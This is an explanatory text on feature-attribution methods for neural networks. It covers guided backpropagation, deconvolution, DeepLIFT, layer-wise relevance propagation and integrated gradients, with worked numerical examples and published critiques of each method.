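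Occlusion measures the effect of a real change to the input, but the result depends on which change is made. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found that the colour of the occluding square affects which regions appear important. They explain that classifiers are very sensitive to edges, so a plain square may introduce a new feature. Their software can instead fill the square with random pixel values, an idea they took from Bolei Zhou and colleagues.

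The size of the covering square also affects the result. At B in the small network, covering one input has no effect, but a square large enough to cover both would lower the output by 1. Checking whether a map agrees with the effect of removing inputs relies on the same idea.

### Three rules for passing a signal back

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the gradient layer by layer and showed that they are almost the same computation. Both send the signal back through the flipped filters at a convolution, and only to the position recorded by the switch at max pooling. They differ only at a ReLU, where backpropagation lets a signal through if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass, while the deconvnet lets it through if the signal itself is positive.

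The claim that the deconvnet shows causes therefore rests on this one difference. This is an odd basis, because a ReLU with a negative input contributes nothing to the layers above, yet the deconvnet still passes positive signals back through it.

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the deconvnet to a classifier that had no max pooling and therefore no switches to record. Without switches, the deconvnet produced recognisable patterns for the lower layers but not for the higher ones. They argued that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which the weights alone can reconstruct, while a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so a reconstruction needs information about the particular image.

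Guided backpropagation supplies this information by applying both conditions at once. If z is the input to the ReLU on the forward pass and r is the signal that arrives from the layer above, the rules are:

- Gradient: pass r if z > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- Deconvolution: pass r if r > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- Guided backpropagation: pass r if z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise pass 0.

| z | r | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
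|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals because these belong to units that lower the activation they wanted to visualize. To compare the methods, they added max pooling to the trained network so that the deconvnet would have switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network trained with pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

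These comparisons were based on visual quality. Grün and colleagues used the same criterion when they concluded that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest view of the features important for classification. A sharp picture of the object is a plausible explanation, but the comparisons did not examine whether it was also faithful to the model.

### Evidence that works by switching something off

In the small network, deconvolution and guided backpropagation give both inputs a score of 0 at A, although removing either input would halve the output. At A, the ReLU receives 0.4, so the unit h is active. The output is y = 1 − h, so the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1. Backpropagation passes this signal on and multiplies it by each input's weight, which is also −1, giving each input a score of 1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation instead set the signal to zero before it reaches the inputs,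 because it is negative.

The two inputs raise y by suppressing a unit that would have lowered it. In an image classifier, a mane might likewise support "lion" partly by switching off a unit that counts against "lion". Neither rule can detect evidence that acts through this kind of suppression.

It might seem that a score of 0 is a reasonable answer to a different question, such as which inputs directly excite the output. But then the answer depends on how someone happened to build the network. Take this alternative:

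y = max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

For inputs that are zero or more, which is all that amounts of evidence can be, this network gives exactly the same output as the original. Its first ReLU receives a signal of +1 and its second a signal of −1. The scores for each input are then:

| Network and point | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
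| Alternative, at A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original, at B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative, at B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is the same for both networks because their outputs respond to changes in the input in the same way. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation give different scores for the two networks, even though the networks always produce the same output. In the alternative network, these methods appear to solve the saturation problem at B, but only because they ignore the unit that causes it.

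### Recovering the image from a random network

A large image classifier has thousands of units with positive signals, so its guided maps are rarely blank. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyzes how those signals combine, starting with an untrained network. The network has an input layer, one convolutional layer followed by a ReLU, and an output layer that gives the logits. Its weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.

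Consider one small patch p of the image, such as a three-by-three square. Filter i has weights w(i), and its response to the patch contributes to the chosen logit with weight v(i). A filter fires if w(i) · p is positive, which means that it points to the same side as the patch. The three methods return these sums for the patch:

- Gradient: the sum of v(i) · w(i) over the filters that fire.
- Deconvolution: the sum of max(0, v(i)) · w(i) over all the filters.
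- Guided backpropagation: the sum of max(0, v(i)) · w(i) over the filters that fire.

Suppose, for example, that a patch has two pixels, p = (1, 0), and that there are many filters in each of the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each direction, half the filters have v = 1 and half have v = −1. Only filters in the first two directions fire.

Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that fire with v = 1. Their sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is twice the patch. In the gradient, every filter that fires with v = 1 has a partner with v = −1, so they cancel. Deconvolution keeps filters in all four directions, which also cancel. With truly random weights the cancellation is not exact, and the irregular remainder looks like noise once the map is rescaled for display.

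Nie and colleagues prove the general version. As the number of filters grows, the average term in the guided sum approaches

(c² / 2π) · p / |p|

where c is the standard deviation of the weights and |p| is the length of the patch as a vector. The overlapping patches then add up to approximately the input image. The logit does not appear in this formula. Choosing another class changes the values of v, but about half of them are still positive, so the picture stays the same.

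The recovery is approximate partly because the formula divides each patch by its length. The proof assumes that all patches have the same length. When their lengths differ, the formula recovers faint patches as strongly as vivid ones.

The result depends on small filters, because the random parts of a short vector average out quickly. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand three-by-three filters on a colour image are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a network where every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, guided backpropagation produced noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, the picture was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

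Max pooling makes deconvolution behave more like guided backpropagation. A filter that doesn't fire gives zero after the ReLU, so the largest value in a pooling window usually comes from a position where the filter did fire. The switches send the signal back to that position, so they largely enforce the condition on z that deconvolution lacks. The match is imperfect because pooling can also discard a position where the filter fired, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

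Their experiments agreed with the theory. In a three-layer network with random weights, only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. When they added max pooling, deconvolution did too. They also gave random weights to VGG-16, a widely used image network with 16 weight layers. Both methods reproduced the fine details of the photograph, while the gradient was noise.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) later showed that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as the filters are equally likely to point in any direction. Consistent with this, weights drawn from a ring recovered the image about as well as normally distributed ones, but weights drawn from a cube, which favours the directions of its corners, did worse.

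### Class decisions in trained networks

The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose filters are far from random. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation still recovers part of the image in these networks. Many first-layer filters learn to detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and is missing from the recovered image. Higher layers remove more patches, such as parts of the background. The result often looks like a clean outline of the object.

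A guided map therefore contains information about what the network learned. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it. The two looked very similar, except that guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

Their argument that this picture does not depend on the class is less rigorous. They plotted the weights leading into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found nearly identical distributions. They infer that all the units in that layer have almost the same guided map, so any positive combination of these maps gives the same picture. But two units can have the same distribution of weights even if their large weights are on different features. The case for trained networks therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

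For 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation and deconvolution than for the gradient. A map that hardly changes with the class can't explain why the network chose one class over another. However, a large distance alone doesn't show that the gradient is faithful, since they also found it in a random network, where gradient maps are noise.

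In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked unchanged, but the network now classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided and deconvnet maps hardly changed and still showed a panda. Stability across similar-looking images is normally a merit in a map, but not here, because the decision to be explained had changed.

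They also gave VGG-16 its trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, the guided map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers, which turn features into a class, were trained or random. Sarpong and Commey therefore use guided backpropagation as their example of a modified backward rule that fails randomization tests.

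These problems do more harm to the methods' use as explanations of decisions than to their original purpose. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what excites a unit, and a partial copy of the image can help with that. But presenting the copy as the evidence for a class is misleading.

### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that insensitivity to the class is common among methods that replace the gradient with a backward rule of their own. Many of these methods begin with the logit as a total score and divide it among the units of each lower layer in turn. One popular rule passes each unit's score to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

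share of input j = max(0, w(j) · a(j)) / [sum of max(0, w(k) · a(k)) over all inputs k]

where a(j) is the value of input j and w(j) is its weight. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all use this rule.

The shares are never negative, and passing scores through many such layers mixes them until the starting point barely affects the result. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If the whole score starts on the left, it becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. If it starts on the right, these numbers are reversed. After a few more layers, the two results are practically identical.

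Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, which determine the class, can then change only the scale of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

Signals with both positive and negative values need not merge in this way. For example, if each layer turns the pair (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), two signals that start at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers.

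To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues placed two random signals at a late layer, passed both back and calculated the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In VGG-16 and a 50-layer network, nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the positive-share rule gave a median above 0.999999. For one photograph, that rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

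The proof does not apply to deconvolution and guided backpropagation, because both methods rectify the backward signal, which then no longer passes through a fixed product of matrices. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

They suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. There is no correct map to compare with, so it is easy to blame the network when a map looks strange. The standard image collections also mostly show one type of object per picture, so a map that always marks the object seems to explain the class.

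Zheng and colleagues object that if the later layers had no influence, as this theory implies, no change to their weights should affect the map. But when they set most of the weights in those layers to zero, instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. This narrows the result more than it refutes it, because the theorem describes the limit of many layers, and Sixt and colleagues had already noted that convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones.

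Zheng and colleagues also interpret these maps more favourably, as showing the information the network used rather than importance scores. They tested this interpretation by feeding guided maps back into a classifier of small photographs as if they were images. When the map alone produced nearly the same result as the photograph, the original classification was more likely to be correct. Guided maps could therefore help users spot errors, but as with Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation, this would not make them faithful.

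Gradients and averages of gradients avoid the convergence because they keep negative signals. The basic version of LRP, which equals the gradient times the input in networks built from ReLUs, max pooling and linear layers, also avoids it. Occlusion does too, since it runs the real network from start to finish. Sixt and colleagues caution that these methods may have other limitations.

Attempts to repair the affected rules were less successful. Giving negative contributions enough weight in LRP prevented the convergence but made the maps noisy. Another version used the basic rule for the fully connected layers and a modified rule for the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, changing the later layers did alter this version's maps, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or dimmer, while the details within each region stayed the same.

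DeepLIFT was the only modified rule in the study that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight switches a contribution from one group to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this switching, DeepLIFT converged too.

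## DeepLIFT: propagating differences in activation

Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) to address zero gradients like those at B in the small network. The method accounts for the difference between the network's output and its output at a baseline, rather than predicting the effect of a small change to the input. The user chooses a baseline to suit the problem, such as an all-black image for white digits on a black background.

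### Contributions and multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline, so every unit has two activations. If a unit t has activation t0 at the baseline, its difference-from-reference is

Δt = t − t0

("Reference" is the DeepLIFT papers' word for the baseline.) Each unit x that feeds into t then receives a contribution C(x, t), its part of that difference. The contributions must satisfy

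C(x1, t) + C(x2, t) + ... = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. It is the completeness property, but they require it at every unit inside the network as well as at the output.

To pass contributions back through several layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a derivative, but it covers the whole distance from the baseline instead of a tiny step. If x affects the output z through the units y1, y2 and so on, the multipliers combine by a chain rule:

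m(x, z) = m(x, y1)·m(y1, z) + m(x, y2)·m(y2, z) + ...

This rule preserves completeness. The contributions to each unit y add up to Δy, and the contributions of those units to z add up to Δz, so the contributions of the original inputs also add up to Δz. A single backward pass gives all the scores.

For a weighted sum, the Linear rule uses each input's weight as its multiplier. The bias cancels out because it is the same in both runs. For a unit with a single input, such as a ReLU, completeness requires the input to account for the whole change in output, so the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. If the change in input is close to zero, the rule uses the derivative instead.

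Here is the small network at B, with (0, 0) as the baseline:

| Quantity | At the baseline | At B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multipliers are −1 from x1 to the sum, (−1)/(−2) = 0.5 from the sum to h, and −1 from h to y. Their product is 0.5, and x1 has changed by 1, so its score is also 0.5. The score for x2 is the same. At A, the ReLU's multiplier is 1 and each input has a score of 0.3.

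DeepLIFT thus gives B an equal share of the change that the two inputs produced together, which is one of the candidate scores considered earlier.

### Thresholds and the choice of output

A common way to turn a gradient into a contribution is to multiply it by the input, which estimates the effect of setting the input to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues showed how badly this can behave near a threshold, using a ReLU with a bias of −10:

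y = max(0, x − 10)

For the function max(0, x − 10), the output and the gradient times the input are both 0 at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but the gradient times the input is 10.01, and the bias gets the remaining −10. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0 at the first point and 0.01 at the second, because the score equals the change in the output. In a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero baseline, DeepLIFT and gradient times input agree, because each ReLU's multiplier then equals its derivative, which is 1 or 0.

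Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability, because completeness can make scores for a saturated probability misleading. Suppose the logit is x1 + x2 and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and x1 gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost 1, but x1 gets only 0.25, even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

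Using logits brings back the problem of terms common to all classes, which Srinivas and Fleuret raised. To correct for these terms, DeepLIFT subtracts each input's average contribution over all classes. In the earlier example with logits 2·x1 + 5·x2 and 5·x2, the contributions of x1 and x2 to the first logit at (1, 1) are 2 and 5, and their averages over the two classes are 1 and 5. Subtracting leaves 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

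### When one input cancels another

The Rescale rule can hide an input that the output needs. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns the smaller of two inputs:

min(x1, x2) = x1 − max(0, x1 − x2)

At (3, 1), the ReLU's input and output are both 2, so the final output is 3 − 2 = 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's multiplier is 1, so x1 contributes 3 to the ReLU and x2 contributes −1. The ReLU's output is subtracted, so x1 gets 3 − 3 = 0 and x2 gets 1. But without x1 the final output would be 0, and the attributions don't reflect that x2 can lower the ReLU's output only because x1 has raised it.

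Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive contributions to a ReLU's input, Δx+, from the negative ones, Δx−. It measures the effect of the positive group on its own and then its effect when the negative group is already present, and takes the average:

Δy+ = ½·[f(x0 + Δx+) − f(x0)] + ½·[f(x0 + Δx− + Δx+) − f(x0 + Δx−)]

where f is the ReLU and x0 is its input at the baseline. The formula for Δy− exchanges the two groups. In the example, x0 = 0, Δx+ = 3 and Δx− = −1. The positive group raises the ReLU's output by 3 on its own and by 2 when the negative group is present, so Δy+ = 2.5. The negative group does nothing on its own and lowers the output by 1 when the positive group is present, so Δy− = −0.5. Subtracting these from the direct contributions gives x1 a score of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x2 a score of 0.5.

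The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives the same scores. To compute it, we switch the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, credit each with the change it causes, and average each input's credit over all possible orders. For the minimum of 3 and 1, the first input switched changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

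RevealCancel matches the Shapley value here because each group contains a single input. When a group contains several inputs, RevealCancel divides the credit among them in proportion to the size of their contributions. For example, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) equals 0.5 at (1, 0.5), and both contributions are positive, so the inputs are in the same group. RevealCancel, like Rescale, gives x1 about 0.33 and x2 about 0.17. The Shapley value gives each input 0.25 because neither passes the threshold alone.

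Computing exact Shapley values for an image is rarely practical. The pixels of a 100-by-100 image can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways. Jung and Oh (2021) say in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* that DeepLIFT's scores match the Shapley values exactly if the layers are linear, but tend to drift away from them as they pass through many nonlinear layers. They therefore used DeepLIFT only for the last part of an image network, from the logits back to the last convolutional layer. That part is entirely linear in some common designs.

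Whether Rescale fails on the minimum is debatable. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the same function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients. Their method also gives all the credit to the smaller input, which they call the critical variable, and they consider the choice between this answer and an equal split "somewhat subjective". At (3, 1), a small increase in x2 raises the output, while an increase in x1 does not. Rescale thus identifies the input that limits the output, while RevealCancel identifies both inputs needed to produce it.

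RevealCancel also has a disadvantage when a unit's output stays at zero. If a ReLU's input starts at 0 and receives contributions of +2 and −3, its output does not change, so Rescale assigns zero to both contributions, while RevealCancel assigns them +1 and −1. Shrikumar and colleagues note that this is undesirable if the input is merely noise.

### The first version and its tests

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, had already described DeepLIFT with the chain rule and the rule later named Rescale. This first version did not separate positive and negative contributions. Its rule for max pooling gave all the credit to whichever input was currently largest, but the 2017 paper lists how to treat max pooling as an open question. The difficulty is that the largest value may be in different positions for the baseline and the input. If a pooling window holds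 (0, 3) for the baseline and (4, 1) for the input, its output rises by 1, but the largest value moves from the second position to the first.

The evidence in the first paper was also weaker. It showed maps from several methods side by side for small photographs in 200 classes. In a second test, a network had to detect whether the patterns GATA and CAGATG both appeared in a DNA sequence of 200 letters. In the example shown, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while the gradient times the input missed GATA. The 2017 paper replaced these comparisons with two quantitative experiments.

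### Erasing parts of digits

In the first experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and reached 99.2% accuracy on test images. They then tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. They used 1,000 images of the original digit to measure how far this moved the network's log-odds from the original class towards the target.

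DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds more than any other backpropagation-based method. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input, so Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon in this network. Guided backpropagation did poorly, which is unsurprising because its maps depend so little on the class.

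The test suits methods with a black baseline, because erasing a pixel makes it black. It fairly tests whether DeepLIFT's scores measure what they are meant to measure. But it is less useful for comparing DeepLIFT with methods such as guided backpropagation, whose scores are not meant to measure the effect of turning a pixel black.

### Finding planted motifs in DNA

The second experiment used simulated DNA. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs, and researchers want to find these motifs by examining trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and planted up to three copies of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained one network on three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1 and detecting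 whether both were present.

For each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 high scores when the task is to detect TAL1 and low scores when it is to detect GATA1. For the task that requires both, it should score both motifs highly, especially when they occur together. The results were as follows:

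- Guided backpropagation times the input gave TAL1 positive scores even when the task was to detect GATA1. It also failed to reveal that the two motifs worked together.
- For both guided backpropagation and the gradient, each multiplied by the input, the scores jumped suddenly at a certain strength of match and then barely distinguished stronger matches. Weak matches could therefore receive undeservedly high scores, as in the example of the ReLU with a bias of −10.
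- The gradient times the input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a total score of zero or less on the task that required both motifs. With RevealCancel, DeepLIFT had no such misses.

The last failure fits the example of the minimum, since "both present" is also limited by whichever motif has less evidence.

On simulated DNA, unlike on the digits, RevealCancel was not the best choice for every layer. Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using it only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers. They suggest that convolutional units act as motif detectors, so the input to an inactive one may just be noise. This is reasonable, but the best version of DeepLIFT still depended on the task. The planted motifs in simulated DNA show which version works better, but a researcher studying a real genome has no known answer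 to check against.

### DeepLIFT in genomics today

DeepLIFT has become a standard tool in this field. *Machine learning tools for deciphering the regulatory logic of enhancers*, a recent review, describes DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco as the two state-of-the-art approaches to interpreting such models. TF-MoDISco finds recurring motifs from contribution scores, so researchers often use it with DeepLIFT.

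Many studies apply DeepLIFT to ChromBPNet, a network that Pampari and colleagues published in 2025. It predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is to proteins, and researchers often use it to investigate genetic variants that lie outside genes. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, the researchers gave five trained copies of the network a stretch of 2,114 letters around a variant and calculated DeepLIFT scores, then changed the letter at the variant's position and repeated the calculation. *Integrating multi-omic QTLs and predictive models reveals regulatory architectures* took a similar approach on a larger scale, scoring 159,908 variants in a type of immune cell and using contribution scores to find the motifs that the variants probably disrupt.

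DNA has no obvious equivalent of a black image to use as a baseline, so *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* compares each sequence with 20 shuffled copies of itself. Shuffling breaks up the motifs but preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. Averaging DeepLIFT scores over several baselines in this way is called DeepSHAP. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) demonstrates it on a network that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather and the calendar. The network predicted 2,994 rentals for one cold day, and the scores added up to −1,416, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for the baseline days.

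Geneticists usually treat the scores as a source of hypotheses to check. For example, *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* discarded a motif for the protein Oct4 that TF-MoDISco had found in models of mouse stem cells. The motif did not appear consistently in models trained on different parts of the data, and the 132 places where it occurred showed poor evidence of Oct4 binding in a laboratory assay. Such checks help prevent false biological conclusions, but they are less informative about DeepLIFT itself, since a spurious motif could come from the model, the scores or the program that groups them.

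Additive scores also can't show that two motifs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. *ChromBPNet* describes such a pair, FOS and TEAD, which interact this way only when they are six letters apart. The researchers established this by comparing the network's predictions for the pair with its predictions for each motif alone.

Most of this work probably uses a simpler method than the one that did best in 2017. *DeepLIFT*, the software page of Kundaje's laboratory, says that the usual alternatives to its own code, including the standard DeepSHAP software, lack RevealCancel, the rule that recovered the missed TAL1 motifs. Captum, another of these alternatives, supports only the Rescale rule, according to its *deep lift* documentation.

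### Equivalent networks with different scores

DeepLIFT's rules follow the network's internal structure, and this led to the main objection to the method. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They argue that an attribution method should give such networks identical scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Their counterexample is a pair of networks:

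f = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

g = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The networks differ in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. When x1 is at least 1, this makes no difference, and when x1 is below 1, both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), both outputs are 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores for x1 and x2 are:

| Network | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
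| g | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Each pair of contributions adds up to 1, so we can't use completeness to decide which is right. In f, the value entering the last ReLU rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the output rises only from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and both contributions are halved. In g, the threshold reduces the contribution of x1 from 3 to 2 before x2 enters the calculation, so x2 keeps its full effect of −1.

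Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which they say holds for derivatives but not for finite differences. But their inequality illustrating this is an equality whenever the intermediate unit changes, because that unit's difference cancels. The problem arises when a unit has several inputs. A finite change in its output can then be divided among them in more than one way, and the division depends on where the network combines them.

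RevealCancel gives f and g the same scores, which are also the Shapley values, but it does not satisfy the requirement in general. For example, two networks can find the smallest of three numbers in different ways. The first compares the first two numbers, then compares the smaller one with the third. The second starts with the last two. For the input (3, 2, 1), RevealCancel splits the credit equally at each comparison, giving scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for the first network and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the second. The Shapley value is one third for each input in both networks.

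The objection matters in practice because large networks have more parameters than they need. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could produce either of two equivalent networks depending on its random starting point, and that this should not change the explanation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, among the methods that meet the requirement.

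One reply is that the problem is small in ordinary networks. Kundajelab's software page cites independent researchers who found a very high correlation between scores from Rescale and those from integrated gradients, which satisfy implementation invariance. This agreement gives users some reassurance, but it does not show that either method is faithful.

A more fundamental reply rejects the requirement. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that represents how a model reached its prediction. By that definition, two models that reach the same prediction differently may need different explanations. The scores for g support this view because they match its steps exactly: 2 units of x1 pass the threshold, and x2 removes 1 of them.

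The scores for f are harder to defend in this way. Its last ReLU adds up contributions of 3 and −1 and a bias of −1, and this sum doesn't determine which input the bias should be assigned to. Assigning it all to x1 would give 2 and −1, as in g. The Rescale rule instead halves both contributions, which is a convention for dividing the output between the inputs, not a step the network performs.

Scores can even depend on how a programmer writes the same calculation. Captum's usual mechanism works on a network's named components and doesn't detect operations written as direct function calls, so its source code includes a separate routine that applies the Rescale rule to those calls. These differences have nothing to do with how the model reaches its decision and can't be justified by appealing to the model's reasoning.

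## Dividing the output among the inputs: axioms, baselines and their limits

DeepLIFT is one of several methods that treat the model's output as a total and divide it among the inputs. The most closely related methods are gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. The case for trusting them rests largely on axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable division should satisfy.

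### Gradient times input

The simplest of these methods multiplies each input by its derivative. As Koenen and Wright explain, this amounts to using the first-order Taylor expansion at the input x to estimate the output for an all-zero input:

f(0) ≈ f(x) − [x1·∂f/∂x1 + x2·∂f/∂x2 + ...]

The products in the brackets therefore add up to roughly f(x) − f(0). In the small network, each input gets 0.3 at A, and the total of 0.6 is exactly right. At B both derivatives are zero, so the scores are also zero and account for none of the output of 1.

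Multiplying by the input also changes what the scores mean. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first. Both sets of scores are correct, though they rank the investments in opposite orders.

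### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted positive scores for evidence that something is present in an image and negative scores for evidence against it. Their method, LRP, calls the output the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit k then passes its relevance R(k) down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

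share of unit i = R(k) · a(i)·w(i,k) / [sum of a(j)·w(j,k) over all inputs j of unit k]

where a(i) is the activation of unit i and w(i,k) is the weight that unit k applies to it. For example, suppose that a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 4 and −1, which add up to 3. It passes down 8 and −2. The second share is negative because that input worked against the total. Every unit passes on exactly what it received, so the relevance of each layer adds up to the output.

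Biases complicate this, because a bias treated as an input also receives a share of the relevance. At A in the small network, the output of 0.6 is the sum of a bias of 1 and a contribution of −0.4 from h. Dividing the −0.4 gives 0.3 to each input and −1 to the bias inside h. The two biases cancel, so the inputs' shares add up to the whole output. At B, h is zero, so all the relevance goes to the output's bias.

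Shrikumar and colleagues showed that these scores equal gradient times input for any ReLU network in which the biases take their shares. The formula above is only one way to keep the total constant. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by its constraints and left the exact rule open. The positive-share rule, whose maps lose the influence of the later layers, also keeps the total constant.

### Integrated gradients

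Sundararajan and colleagues argued that attribution methods are hard to test. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the fault may lie with the attribution method, with the model, or with the unnatural image that the deletion produced. They found no experiment that could separate these possibilities, so they listed the properties that a good method should have and derived their method from them.

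Their method follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input travelled:

IG(i) = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xi at the point x′ + α·(x − x′)] dα

In the small network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the line to B passes through the points (α, α). The derivative for x1 is 1 until x1 + x2 reaches 1, at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. The derivative averages 0.5 and x1 moves by 1, so x1's score is 0.5. In a real network, a computer approximates the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually bring the approximation within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

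Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only derivatives of the function. For the equivalent networks f and g, where Rescale gave two different answers, integrated gradients give x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The method also satisfies these axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails here because of saturation.
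- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

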